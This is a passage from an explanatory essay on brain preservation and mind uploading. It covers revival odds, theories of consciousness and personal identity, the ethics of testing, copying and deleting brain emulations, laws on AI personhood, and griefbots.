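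German, Akdas and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, vitrified slices of mouse brain and whole mouse brains, and revived the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026) reports that electrical signals reappeared and spread normally after thawing. The researchers could also trigger long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses that many neuroscientists think underlies learning. The recovery was short, and nobody revived a mouse. The ability to strengthen synapses also doesn't show that the mouse's old memories were still there. But neurons that can do this after vitrification must have kept much of their molecular machinery, which pictures of synapses can't show.

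### What doctors and neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025. The survey described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, whose brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses and the positions of key molecules. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5% that the brain still held much of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future.

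The 25.5% figure concerns whether the information would still be there if the preservation had gone extremely well, though it is easily mistaken for a one-in-four chance of revival. Asked more generally whether preservation might lead to some form of revival, 27.9% of the physicians found it plausible and 47% implausible. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5% with the 22% of patients who survive to reach a hospital ward after resuscitation from a cardiac arrest elsewhere. The comparison is misleading because the 22% comes from counting actual survivors, and nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

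Most physicians are not experts on memory either. Neuroscientists are a better group to ask, and they were more hopeful. In an earlier survey by the same team, 312 neuroscientists gave a median estimate of about 40%. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* reports that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but that they did not agree on which physical details matter. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Physicians who knew more about preservation also gave it better odds, perhaps because what they learned raised their estimates or because enthusiasts read more about it.

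The physicians' views on the law may matter more than their probability estimates. About 71% would allow doctors to give dying patients a blood thinner solely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44% would allow preservation to begin once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% would not. Allowing this earlier start would let doctors preserve people under conditions much closer to those of Song's first pig.

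### Multiplying the chances

For a person to be revived, a team must preserve the brain in time, the brain must retain the necessary information, and its storage must last. Someone must then develop a revival method and choose to use it on that brain. The overall chance of revival is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier stages.

The figures below are illustrative. Only the 25.5% comes from a survey, and the storage figures assume that an organisation has a 1% chance of failing each year.

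| Condition | Unplanned death, century-long wait | Planned death, ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved in time | 30% | 90% |
| Information retained | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Storage lasts | 37% | 90% |
| Revival technology developed | 50% | 80% |
| Someone uses it on this brain | 50% | 80% |
| **Overall chance** | **0.7%** | **13%** |

Using the neuroscientists' 40% instead of the physicians' 25.5% raises the totals to about 1% and 21%. All the totals could be far too high or too low. The 30% is probably too high for someone who dies unexpectedly, since few people collapse within twelve minutes of a trained team, and dementia may have destroyed much of the information before death.

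The later conditions also depend on the earlier ones. Andrew McKenzie, one of the survey's authors, argues in *how likely is brain preservation to work* that they all depend heavily on whether the basic idea is sound. If preserved brains contain people's memories, scientists will probably find this out, and more people will then pay to protect the brains and work on reviving them. If the brains do not contain memories, good storage will not help. Multiplying cautious probabilities for each condition as if they were independent would therefore be a mistake.

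Superintelligence would affect the total mainly by shortening the wait. At a 1% yearly risk of failure, storage has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, 37% of lasting a century and 5% of lasting three centuries. So preservation gives people who die too early some chance of benefiting from slow human research, but a much better one if superintelligence shortens the wait. A patient with a week to live loses very little by planning her death around preservation. Someone with ten good years left who did the same would give up those years for about a one in eight chance, even on the hopeful figures in the table.

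## Would an upload be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Even if a later team emulated a preserved brain perfectly, the emulation might feel nothing, or might be only a copy of the person who died. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates these problems in *Mind Uploading* by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would be conscious in just the way he is, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So evidence that uploads are conscious would not by itself show that anyone survives uploading.

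Suppose Anna, a 70-year-old violinist, agrees to a scan that destroys her brain. Technicians use the scan to start two emulations of her brain, in identical robot bodies in separate rooms. Both copies remember signing the consent form, and both say they are Anna. One asks for her violin, and the other phones her sister.

### Do the copies feel anything?

According to functionalism, whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of, so if the emulation reproduces the organisation of Anna's brain, both copies are conscious. According to biological theories, only living tissue can have experiences, so neither copy is conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce experience, so being unable to explain how silicon would do so is no special reason to doubt that it could.

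His main argument imagines replacing Anna's brain one neuron at a time:

1. Surgeons replace a neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have.
2. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before and still says she is conscious.
3. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
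4. If it vanished suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or some tiny part of one, ended a full conscious life. This is very hard to believe.
5. If it faded, then at some stage she saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely describing the red of a rose. She would be badly wrong about her own experience although nothing in her brain had malfunctioned.
6. The most plausible possibility is that it stayed, so the fully artificial system is conscious too.

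The fifth step is the easiest to attack. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's notice their losses when they fail at things they used to do, but Anna would never fail at anything, so her mind could shrink without her knowing. Some neurological patients are badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind people with Anton syndrome, who insist they can see. But those patients walk into furniture, and brain damage explains their mistake. Anna's brain would have no such damage. Her mistake would be very strange but not contradictory, so Chalmers's argument makes conscious uploads plausible but doesn't prove they are possible.

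The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does. An upload with faulty update rules would not match the original brain exactly. This mismatch alone would hardly make it unconscious, since drugs and injuries can change how people's neurons behave without ending their experience.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known objection to the idea that a computer could be conscious. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives notes in Chinese. By following an enormous rule book, he writes replies that convince Chinese speakers outside that they are talking to another Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, understands nothing either. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle invites readers to imagine themselves inside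 the system, carrying out the program.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think his body would then host a second mind that did.

Our intuitions about the room are also a poor guide to brain emulation. Running Anna's emulation takes about 10 billion billion calculations a second, so a man who did one calculation a second would need over 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe, to work through one second of her life. It is hard to be confident about what such a system would feel, if anything.

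Searle's supporters add that a simulated volcano does not erupt. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Being a computer, unlike being wet, depends only on how a system is organised. Chalmers thinks the same is true of consciousness because of the replacement argument.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, provides a more specific objection. It identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much more the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole than they would if the system were split into separate pieces. The neurons of the cortex are densely interconnected, so their Φ is high. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at a time, so Φ stays tiny whatever program is running. On this theory, Anna's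 copies feel essentially nothing if they run on ordinary chips, even if they behave perfectly. But they could be conscious on neuromorphic hardware, in which physical artificial neurons have the same connections as the real ones.

Functionalists can reply with the replacement argument again. Surgeons could connect each neuron's replacement by radio to a program on an ordinary computer. If integrated information theory is right, Anna's consciousness would then fade without her noticing. Supporters of the theory accept this. They also accept a stranger result. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Many people think this discredits the theory. Anyone who takes it seriously should still insist on neuromorphic hardware, which would also satisfy functionalists.

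The transhumanist David Pearce thinks digital computers cannot be conscious subjects. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he calls them "zombies", philosophers' word for things that act without feeling. His reason is the binding problem. When someone sees a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet the person has one experience of one ball. Pearce doubts that separate components exchanging signals could form a single experience. He suspects that brains do this through quantum coherence, in which many particles share one physical state, and a digital computer has nothing equivalent.

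Physicists doubt that even brains maintain quantum coherence for long enough. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that it would last less than a trillionth of a second in a neuron, which takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce accepts that it is this brief but thinks that is long enough. Functionalists answer that Anna's experience is unified because information about the ball's colour, shape and movement is available together to guide what she says and does, and that the same would be true of her copies.

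Pearce's objection is easy to test. He thinks the brain needs consciousness for some of what it does, so an emulation without it should fail at something. If a digital Anna could play, learn and hold a conversation as well as the original, using the same internal steps, that would be strong evidence against him. It would not be evidence against Searle or Tononi, who both think an unconscious copy could behave just like the original.

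### Is either copy Anna?

Suppose both copies are conscious. The main theories of personal identity still disagree about what has happened to Anna.

| Theory | If technicians start one copy | If they start two |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: Anna is a living human animal | She is dead | She is dead |
| Psychological, with the same brain | She is dead | She is dead |
| Psychological, by any route, without branching | The copy is Anna | Neither copy is Anna |
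| Parfit: identity is not what matters | About as good as ordinary survival | About as good as ordinary survival |
| Branching identity | The copy is Anna | Anna survives as both |

The biological view starts from the simplest premise, that people are animals. But suppose surgeons kept Anna's brain alive and discarded the rest of her. She would go on thinking, and it is hard to believe that she would be dead. Some supporters of the biological view therefore say that the brain is the part of the animal that has to survive. Even on this version, the copies would not be Anna, because the scan destroyed her brain.

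On psychological views, Anna survives if someone later has memories, intentions and a character that came from hers in the right way. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* distinguishes narrow and wide versions of this view. The narrow version requires the same brain or other "mental hardware" to carry her mind throughout, while the wide version allows any causal route. Weber considers the narrow version standard, but only the wide version lets a person survive a scan.

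The second copy is a problem for the wide version. If both copies are Anna, they must be the same person as each other. But one could be tuning a violin while the other talks on the phone, and they could soon disagree about who owns the flat. Neither copy has a better claim to be Anna, so a theory that allows only one Anna has to conclude that neither is her. A technician could then end Anna's life by making the second copy in another building, without touching the first. If he made it an hour after the first, she would apparently have survived the scan and died an hour later.

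Chalmers raises a similar problem about scans that leave the original unharmed. If Anna's scan had been of this kind, nearly everyone would say that she was the woman who left the clinic and not the program. It is unclear why killing that woman would turn the program into Anna. One answer is that Anna is whichever later person continues her most closely, but this again makes her survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

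Derek Parfit, the British philosopher and author of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), avoided the problem by denying that identity is what people should care about. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, each waking with the original person's memories. He argued that if one successful transplant would be as good as survival, a second success cannot make the outcome as bad as death. In his view, psychological continuity is what matters, and both of Anna's copies have it. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies this view to uploading and concludes that a person may survive without an organic body.

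Parfit's view removes the paradox, but many people find it hard to live by. If Anna learned before the scan that one copy would be in agony and the other at a party, she would want to know which to expect, and Parfit would tell her there was nothing further to know. In a 2009 talk described in Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers made the view sound less alarming by comparing waking up each morning to the beginning of a new person. If that is all ordinary survival amounts to, an upload might be good enough too.

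Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, published in 2015, holds that Anna herself survives. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend it as the best account of duplication. In their summary, a person can split into several descendants with an equal claim to be the original. The copies are then two people who share a past. The theory must therefore reject the ordinary rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other. Parfit kept that rule but denied that identity is important, so the two views lead to much the same advice about whether to upload.

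Wiley and Koene also compare a person to a book, whose text survives as long as one copy does. The comparison is less comforting once both Annas are awake, because destroying one would take away the future of someone who wanted to live, even though the other would survive.

Of the about 1,000 philosophers who answered a survey question about mind uploading in 2020, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, and 27% that it is survival. They were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact copy from new matter, with 40% choosing death and 35% survival. The copy in that case is a living human being, so the difference suggests that some of those who see uploading as death doubt that the upload would be conscious.

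### Is it safer to go gradually?

Chalmers is confident that the safest way to upload is gradually, while the person stays awake. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Anna's brain each month. It is hard to believe that she dies in any particular month, and if she doesn't, the fully artificial Anna is still her after 100 months, with an unbroken stream of consciousness.

Wiley and Koene think it is a mistake to prefer gradual replacement to scan-and-copy. They compare both methods with a third, in which artificial neurons replace all the real ones at the same instant, and they assume that all three methods produce exactly the same artificial brain. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy then differ mainly in distance, because one puts the new brain inside the skull and the other puts it across the room. But even inside the skull, each artificial neuron sits 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the neuron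 it replaces. If moving a mind's functions that far is harmless, they ask at what distance it would become fatal.

They then make the same argument about speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means replacing a million. No speed seems to mark the boundary between life and death, so they conclude that slow replacement, instant replacement and scan-and-copy all preserve the person or all fail to. They believe all three succeed, but someone who is sure copying is death could use the same argument to reject gradual replacement.

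The difficulty of finding a boundary does not show that the two ends are alike. A mechanic who replaces a car's parts over twenty years returns the same car, while one who scraps it and builds another from new parts does not, and no exact speed separates the two jobs. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, which means that an object's own earlier state causes its later state. A new part needs time to become part of the object, after which it helps to carry the object forward. He illustrates this with an object of *N* parts, *r* of which are replaced in each unit of time. If a new part counts as an old one after *d* units, then the share of the object made up of old parts is

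1 − r·d/N

With 100 parts and *d* = 3, replacing one part at a time keeps the share at 97%, replacing ten at a time lowers it to 70%, and replacing all of them at once lowers it to zero. Weber concludes that a person can reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or copying.

This shows that Wiley and Koene have not proved the methods equivalent, but it gives little reason to go slowly. An artificial neuron that works perfectly does its job from the first signal. If it counted as part of the brain after a hundredth of a second, surgeons could replace the whole brain in one second while keeping the share of old parts at 99%. Weber's argument also depends on the narrow psychological view or something like it. On Parfit's view, how Anna's mind reaches the new hardware does not matter much.

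Gradual replacement is still the safer choice if both procedures work equally well. Nearly every theory on which Anna survives a scan also implies that she survives gradual replacement, while on some theories she survives only gradual replacement. Even on the standard biological view, she might survive it as long as the rest of her body stayed alive. Choosing the gradual method might save her life if Wiley and Koene are wrong, and she loses nothing by it if they are right.

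But it offers no protection if machines cannot be conscious, because Anna's experience would then disappear a little at a time. Putting billions of tiny devices into a living brain might also be much more dangerous than scanning a preserved one. People who die before such devices exist could use them only if doctors first brought their brains back to life.

### Agar's wager

Agar argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. If machines can be conscious, someone who refuses still has a good life and misses only some extra benefits. If machines cannot be conscious, someone who uploads has killed themselves. He calls this Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence.

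An earlier version of Agar's argument seemed to treat any chance above zero that Searle was right as enough reason not to upload. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that nobody could live by a rule against every action that might cause death, since even crossing a road would break it. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the probabilities matter but argued that the risk was still too high, because some intelligent people who have seen all the arguments agree with Searle, and nobody should risk their life on a disputed philosophical theory.

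The wager is easier to assess as a comparison of expected values. Let *c* be the chance that the upload is conscious, and *s* the chance that it is you if it is conscious. *U* is the value to you of the upload's life, and *B* is the value of the life you would give up. Uploading is the better bet when

c · s · U > B

Agar supposes that someone might be 80% confident that computers can think. He assumes that a conscious upload would be you, but this can be doubted separately. If the chance that it would be you, *s*, is 60%, the chance of surviving falls to 48%. The table shows how long an upload's life would have to be to make uploading worthwhile at that chance, if its years are as good as biological ones. In the last column, extra years are assumed to matter less and less, so a life four times as long is worth only twice as much.

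| Who is choosing | Life given up | Upload life needed, if all years count equally | Upload life needed, if extra years count less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone about to die | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| A 40-year-old who will age normally | 45 years | 94 years | 195 years |
| Someone who no longer ages | 1,400 years | 2,900 years | 6,100 years |

Agar is writing about the person in the bottom row. He expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity before uploading works, so people who can upload will already have long and healthy lives to lose. He also argues that an upload's extra powers would be worth less than they seem. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same. An upload whose intelligence kept growing might also stop caring about its children, which few parents would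 want.

Someone who does not age also has good reason to refuse uploading because they can wait for better evidence about it. At Bostrom's figure of a 0.07% risk of death per year, they would have only about a 7% chance of dying during a century of waiting.

The answer is very different for someone about to die. Even with only a 10% chance of surviving as an upload, it would be worthwhile to give up a last month of life for more than ten good months afterward. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a person with terminal cancer, but he thinks such people will be rare by then. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this forecast is irrelevant to anyone facing the choice, because a treatment either exists for them or does not. People whose brains are already in storage have even less to lose, unless doctors might one day revive them biologically.

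A dying person's best reason to refuse uploading is that the upload's life might be terrible. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a commenter mentions the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. If the expected value of the upload's life is negative, greater confidence that it is conscious and is the same person strengthens the case for refusing.

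### Could superintelligence find the answers?

Some of these disputes are partly about facts that a superintelligence could discover. It could find out whether a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does, and whether quantum effects contribute to brain function. It could also measure which kinds of brain activity accompany consciousness in people who can report their experiences, and so test theories such as Tononi's much more thoroughly than neuroscientists can now.

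Going from people to machines is harder, because nobody has what Chalmers calls a "consciousness meter". Asking the uploads would not help much, because Anna's copies would insist that they were conscious, and Searle would expect unconscious copies to say the same. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have artificial parts in their brains and seem unchanged. He may well be right about what people will believe, but their friends and relatives would seem unchanged even if Searle were right.

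Agar allows that a vastly greater intelligence might solve the problem, but he expects people to have to decide whether to upload before one exists, because he thinks people would become that intelligent by uploading. If superintelligent AI comes first, people could ask it before they upload. Agar also notes that philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously, long after physicists and biologists gave up ancient Greek science. This suggests that consciousness is an unusually hard problem, but not that it has no answer. Anna's copy is either conscious or not, even if nobody can tell which.

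There may be no fact about which copy is Anna. A superintelligence could know everything about both copies, including the origin of every memory. If Parfit is right, it would then have nothing left to learn, and calling one of them "Anna" would be a choice about words. Weber thinks there could also be borderline cases in which a person neither clearly survives nor clearly dies. He suggests this seems impossible to us because we imagine our own survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience. Believers in souls would say there is a fact about where Anna went, but a superintelligence might be unable to detect it.

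## What is owed to brain emulations that are tested, copied or switched off?

Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone can tell whether they are conscious. The first ones will be copies of animal brains, and most early attempts will probably go wrong.

### Experiments on minds that might suffer

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with living ones. He says scientists should assume that an emulated mouse could have whatever mental life a real mouse has, so if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail is too. He does not claim to know that software can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that people will probably never agree about it and that he would rather be safe than sorry.

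He also suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out their pain systems. The painkillers could in principle work better than real drugs, because a programmer could block the pain signals and nothing else. But it would be hard to check that they worked. If the programmer had blocked the signals to the muscles by mistake, an emulated mouse would lie still even if it was suffering. Researchers could compare the emulation's internal activity with that of a living mouse on a real painkiller, but this works only if the emulation is accurate, and inaccurate emulations are the most likely to suffer without anyone noticing.

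Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, add that disabling a human emulation's pain centre would probably impair the rest of its mind. It would also make the emulation a less faithful copy, so researchers who want accuracy have a reason to leave the pain centre working.

A badly broken emulation may feel nothing, so the greater danger is one that works well enough to suffer but cannot show it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg warned that an emulation might have rights and a life not worth living, yet be unable to express its wishes. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares building conscious machines to engineering infants with mental disabilities in order to study them, which no ethics committee would approve. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he wants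 a worldwide moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

Metzinger's comparison is a strong argument against tuning human emulations by trial and error, but a much weaker one against emulating worms. Worms may not be able to suffer, and researchers could learn a good deal from emulating them about what goes wrong. A complete moratorium would also take away the only hope of some people whose brains are in storage.

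Bradley and Saad use a story about an emulation named Emma to show what trial and error could involve. A company builds Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She spends long periods in states resembling dreams or psychosis before she can think coherently. The company then tests her loyalty, for example by tricking her into believing she has escaped, and erases her memory or adjusts her mind when she makes the wrong choice. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, and makes her suffer. It also deceives, brainwashes, exploits, confines and stunts her, spies on her, and gives her no say in the rules she lives under.

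The story is set in 2080 and involves far more simulated experience than present hardware could support. One stage of Emma's training takes ten million years of experience. If all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 ran uploads at five times human speed, they would produce only about 10,000 years of experience per calendar year. But even one year of something like psychosis would be a serious harm.

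People who upload someone to save her life would have no reason to brainwash her or make her work, so they could avoid most of the ten wrongs. Creating and discarding failed versions would be harder to avoid, because nobody fully knows the brain's update rules. The first upload of Anna, the violinist, might need many corrections, and each faulty version might be a person.

The company might answer that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not otherwise exist. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which helping a colleague get a pay rise does not give someone the right to punch her in the nose. A later version's happiness also does not benefit the versions of Emma the company deleted.

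### Consent before and after the scan

As Sandberg says, the first human volunteer for a destructive scan would be agreeing to something like assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Scientists could tell her how monkeys had fared, but not whether she would survive, which is partly a philosophical question. People join the first trials of dangerous drugs without knowing the outcome, but most of them can withdraw later, and she could not. She should therefore say beforehand who may stop the emulation if it is too damaged to speak for itself.

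A person preserved decades earlier may have agreed only to "revival", without knowing what the method would be. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preservation, notes that some might accept emulation only at a certain fidelity or on certain hardware. Asking the emulation afterwards would not settle whether the person would have agreed. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too. Preservation organisations could reduce the problem now by asking members whether they would accept emulation and how many copies they would allow.

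Suppose instead that Anna agrees to have a second copy do a month of tedious work, after which technicians will delete it. The copy wakes up remembering that she agreed, and finds that she is the one who will die. If she is Anna, as the branching theory of identity says, she did consent, but if she is someone new, another person agreed to her deletion before she existed. Either way, she now knows which copy she is, which Anna did not know when she signed. Anna's signature is good evidence of what the copy will accept, but the copy should be free to change her mind.

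An upload may be asked to accept an edit to her own mind, but the edit might itself make her approve of it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest letting a saved earlier version see the results and then approve or veto them. If an edit removed Anna's grief for her husband, the saved Anna might notice that it had also removed her interest in her friends. This is a good safeguard, but technicians have to run the saved version to ask her, and there are then two Annas who may both want to go on living.

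### Whom to upload first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose choosing the first person to upload much as NASA chose astronauts. Volunteers would be aged 21 to 65, compassionate, averse to conflict and, if possible, experts in AI safety. Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with brain injuries, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence, as well as the researchers and their families. The finalists would live with the research team for as long as the project could afford, partly to give them time to withdraw.

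The long trial period and the ban on relatives are sensible because they protect volunteers from pressure. The other criteria depend on the assumption that the first upload will inevitably become superintelligent. If superintelligent AI comes first and the upload runs at only about five times human speed, the upload's character matters much less to everyone else, and the volunteer's own interests should count for more.

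Feygin and colleagues also plan to support the scanned person for life, as though she would survive the scan. A detailed scan would kill her, so a dying person whose mind is still intact would be a better choice than a healthy 35-year-old AI researcher. Choosing someone who dislikes conflict could also backfire, because that person's upload might put up with mistreatment. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass.

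Feygin and colleagues would like to upload several people in the first round so that they have company. It would be safer to upload one person and wait, because a mistake in the method would then harm one person instead of several.

### Pausing, deleting, restoring and editing

A paused emulation has no experiences and does not change. Its state is more like a deep coma than sleep, because a sleeping brain keeps working. Anyone who calls this death because they think survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness would have to say the same of a general anaesthetic. The harm comes from what happens during the pause. If technicians paused Anna for fifty years, she would wake to find her sister dead. If they never restarted her, she would lose as much as if they had deleted her.

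If an upload is conscious, deleting its only copy kills it, and because it does not age, it might lose centuries of life. The cost of storage is a weak excuse for deletion. At cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing an upload of 3.5 petabytes would cost about $840,000 a year, compared with roughly $350 million to run it. Storage would also give damaged emulations a chance of repair.

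If another copy is still running, how bad it is to delete an emulation depends on the theory of identity. On Parfit's view, deleting one of two copies a minute after the scan destroys almost nothing that matters, because the other has nearly the same mind. Deleting one after they have spent ten years apart destroys a great deal. Some supporters of uploading think that copies become different people as soon as they separate, so deleting either one kills a person, even after a minute.

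Restoring an upload from a backup raises the same disagreement. Sandberg describes an upload who risks her life, is destroyed, and returns without her memories since the last backup, which he calls a "partial death". If the backup was made the night before, then on Parfit's view this is much like losing a day's memories to concussion. If copies are separate people, the upload who took the risk has died, and another descendant of the person backed up that night has taken her place. An upload might therefore go climbing without a rope if she held Parfit's view, but not if she believed that copies are separate people.

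An upload might also volunteer for an agonising experiment on the understanding that researchers will delete her afterwards and restore a backup. The restored upload would remember agreeing but not the pain, which makes the bargain look better than it is. Deleting the upload who suffered does not undo her agony. At the very least, she should be able to stop the experiment while she is in pain.

Editing an emulation has no close equivalent in medicine. Drugs and surgery change minds crudely, but an edit could remove a single belief without leaving a trace. A small edit that an upload asked for is like a treatment. A large enough edit would replace the upload with a different person, at least on psychological views of identity, and there may be no exact point at which this happens.

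Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is more worried about who has the power to make such changes. He quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the system could erase or alter an upload, or copy her without her knowledge. Chomanski compares the upload's dependence to that of a very small child, except that hers could last her whole life. He thinks whether it is acceptable to create such a being depends on the institutions that restrain its keepers, and he prefers several competing institutions to a single authority. Competition would help an upload who could move to another host, but not one whose host kept her existence secret.

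### Training a cheaper copy

A small neural network that imitates an upload would be cheaper to run, but engineers would have to train it on recordings of the upload, who would have to live through whatever they record. The network would need examples to learn how an upload named Anna responds to betrayal or bereavement, so engineers might restart her repeatedly from the same backup and put her through a different misfortune each time.

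A thousand years of such experience would now cost about $70 billion in computing. That expense gives the upload some protection, but less as computing gets cheaper. Recording activity throughout the brain yields far more data per second than watching behaviour, so it might shorten the ordeal. A kinder method would be to record, with the upload's permission, a life she wanted to live anyway, though this would take longer and cover fewer situations.

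### What the law says

No upload exists, but some American states have already passed laws that might apply to one. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and as of June, bills were pending in five other states. Legislatures can repeal such laws, so the article goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently, but an upload who had no vote would find it hard to get them repealed.

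One pending bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", with learning and problem solving as examples. An upload would probably qualify. According to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. Anna's scan would make her legally dead, so her upload could not keep her flat or her violin. The bill had reached a House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469*.

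The politicians proposing to deny AI personhood seem to have chatbots in mind. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people who want to marry their AI companions, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Even if the hammer comparison holds for chatbots, it fits brain emulations poorly, because an emulation would remember a person's childhood. Legislators could exempt brain emulations without changing their position on other AI.

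Research ethics might offer some protection. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, covers identifiable human data, and Feygin and colleagues argue that this would include an emulation. But the Declaration would then protect the upload as Anna's data, so the consent that counted might be Anna's rather than the upload's. Many experiments might also escape review. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which discusses simpler models of people, points out that a simulation run by a clinic or an employer may not count as research.

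### Should an upload have the rights of the person scanned?

The main argument for giving Anna's upload her rights is that it would have her mind. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This would protect Emma too, although she is not a copy of anyone. The principle does not help if uploads feel nothing, so while we don't know whether they do, the argument has to rely on caution. Mistaking a conscious upload for an unconscious program could mean torturing or killing a person, whereas the opposite mistake wastes money and may deprive Anna's heirs of their inheritance.

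The best objection is that if each copy had all the original person's rights, a rich candidate could gain a million votes by copying himself before an election. It is also unclear whether every copy of Anna would be married to her husband, owe her debts or answer for her crimes. Bostrom and Shulman would restrict the creation of digital minds, and might limit the political power of illegally made copies.

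This is a good reason to limit some rights but not others. Giving a second Anna the right not to be tortured, or edited against her will, takes nothing from the first Anna. But copies could share votes and property. Sharing one vote seems fair for copies who separated yesterday, but much less so for two women who have lived apart for fifty years.

A right to keep running is harder to grant because of its cost at present prices. A right to safe storage, with a restart when computing becomes cheaper, would cost a small fraction of that. It would keep the upload from dying, but she could not choose when she woke or who would still be alive then.

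## Can a person live on through a replica built from data?

Nobody has yet uploaded a person, but some bereaved people already exchange messages with an AI version of a parent or grandparent. Journalists and researchers call these programs griefbots or deadbots. They are data replicas, which are AI systems that imitate someone from messages, recordings and other traces, without a brain scan. They don't need superintelligence. Some transhumanists expect a future superintelligence to use the same kind of records to bring the dead back.

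### How present replicas work

The simplest way to make a replica is to describe the dead person to an ordinary chatbot and tell it to answer as they would. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, so its replies will suit the description. With more effort, a user can add years of the person's messages to the prompt, or train the model further on them so that it picks up the person's vocabulary and habits. Other programs can clone a voice from recordings or animate a photograph. In Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, Cambridge researcher Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska explains that anything such an avatar says is only a prediction of how the person would have reacted.

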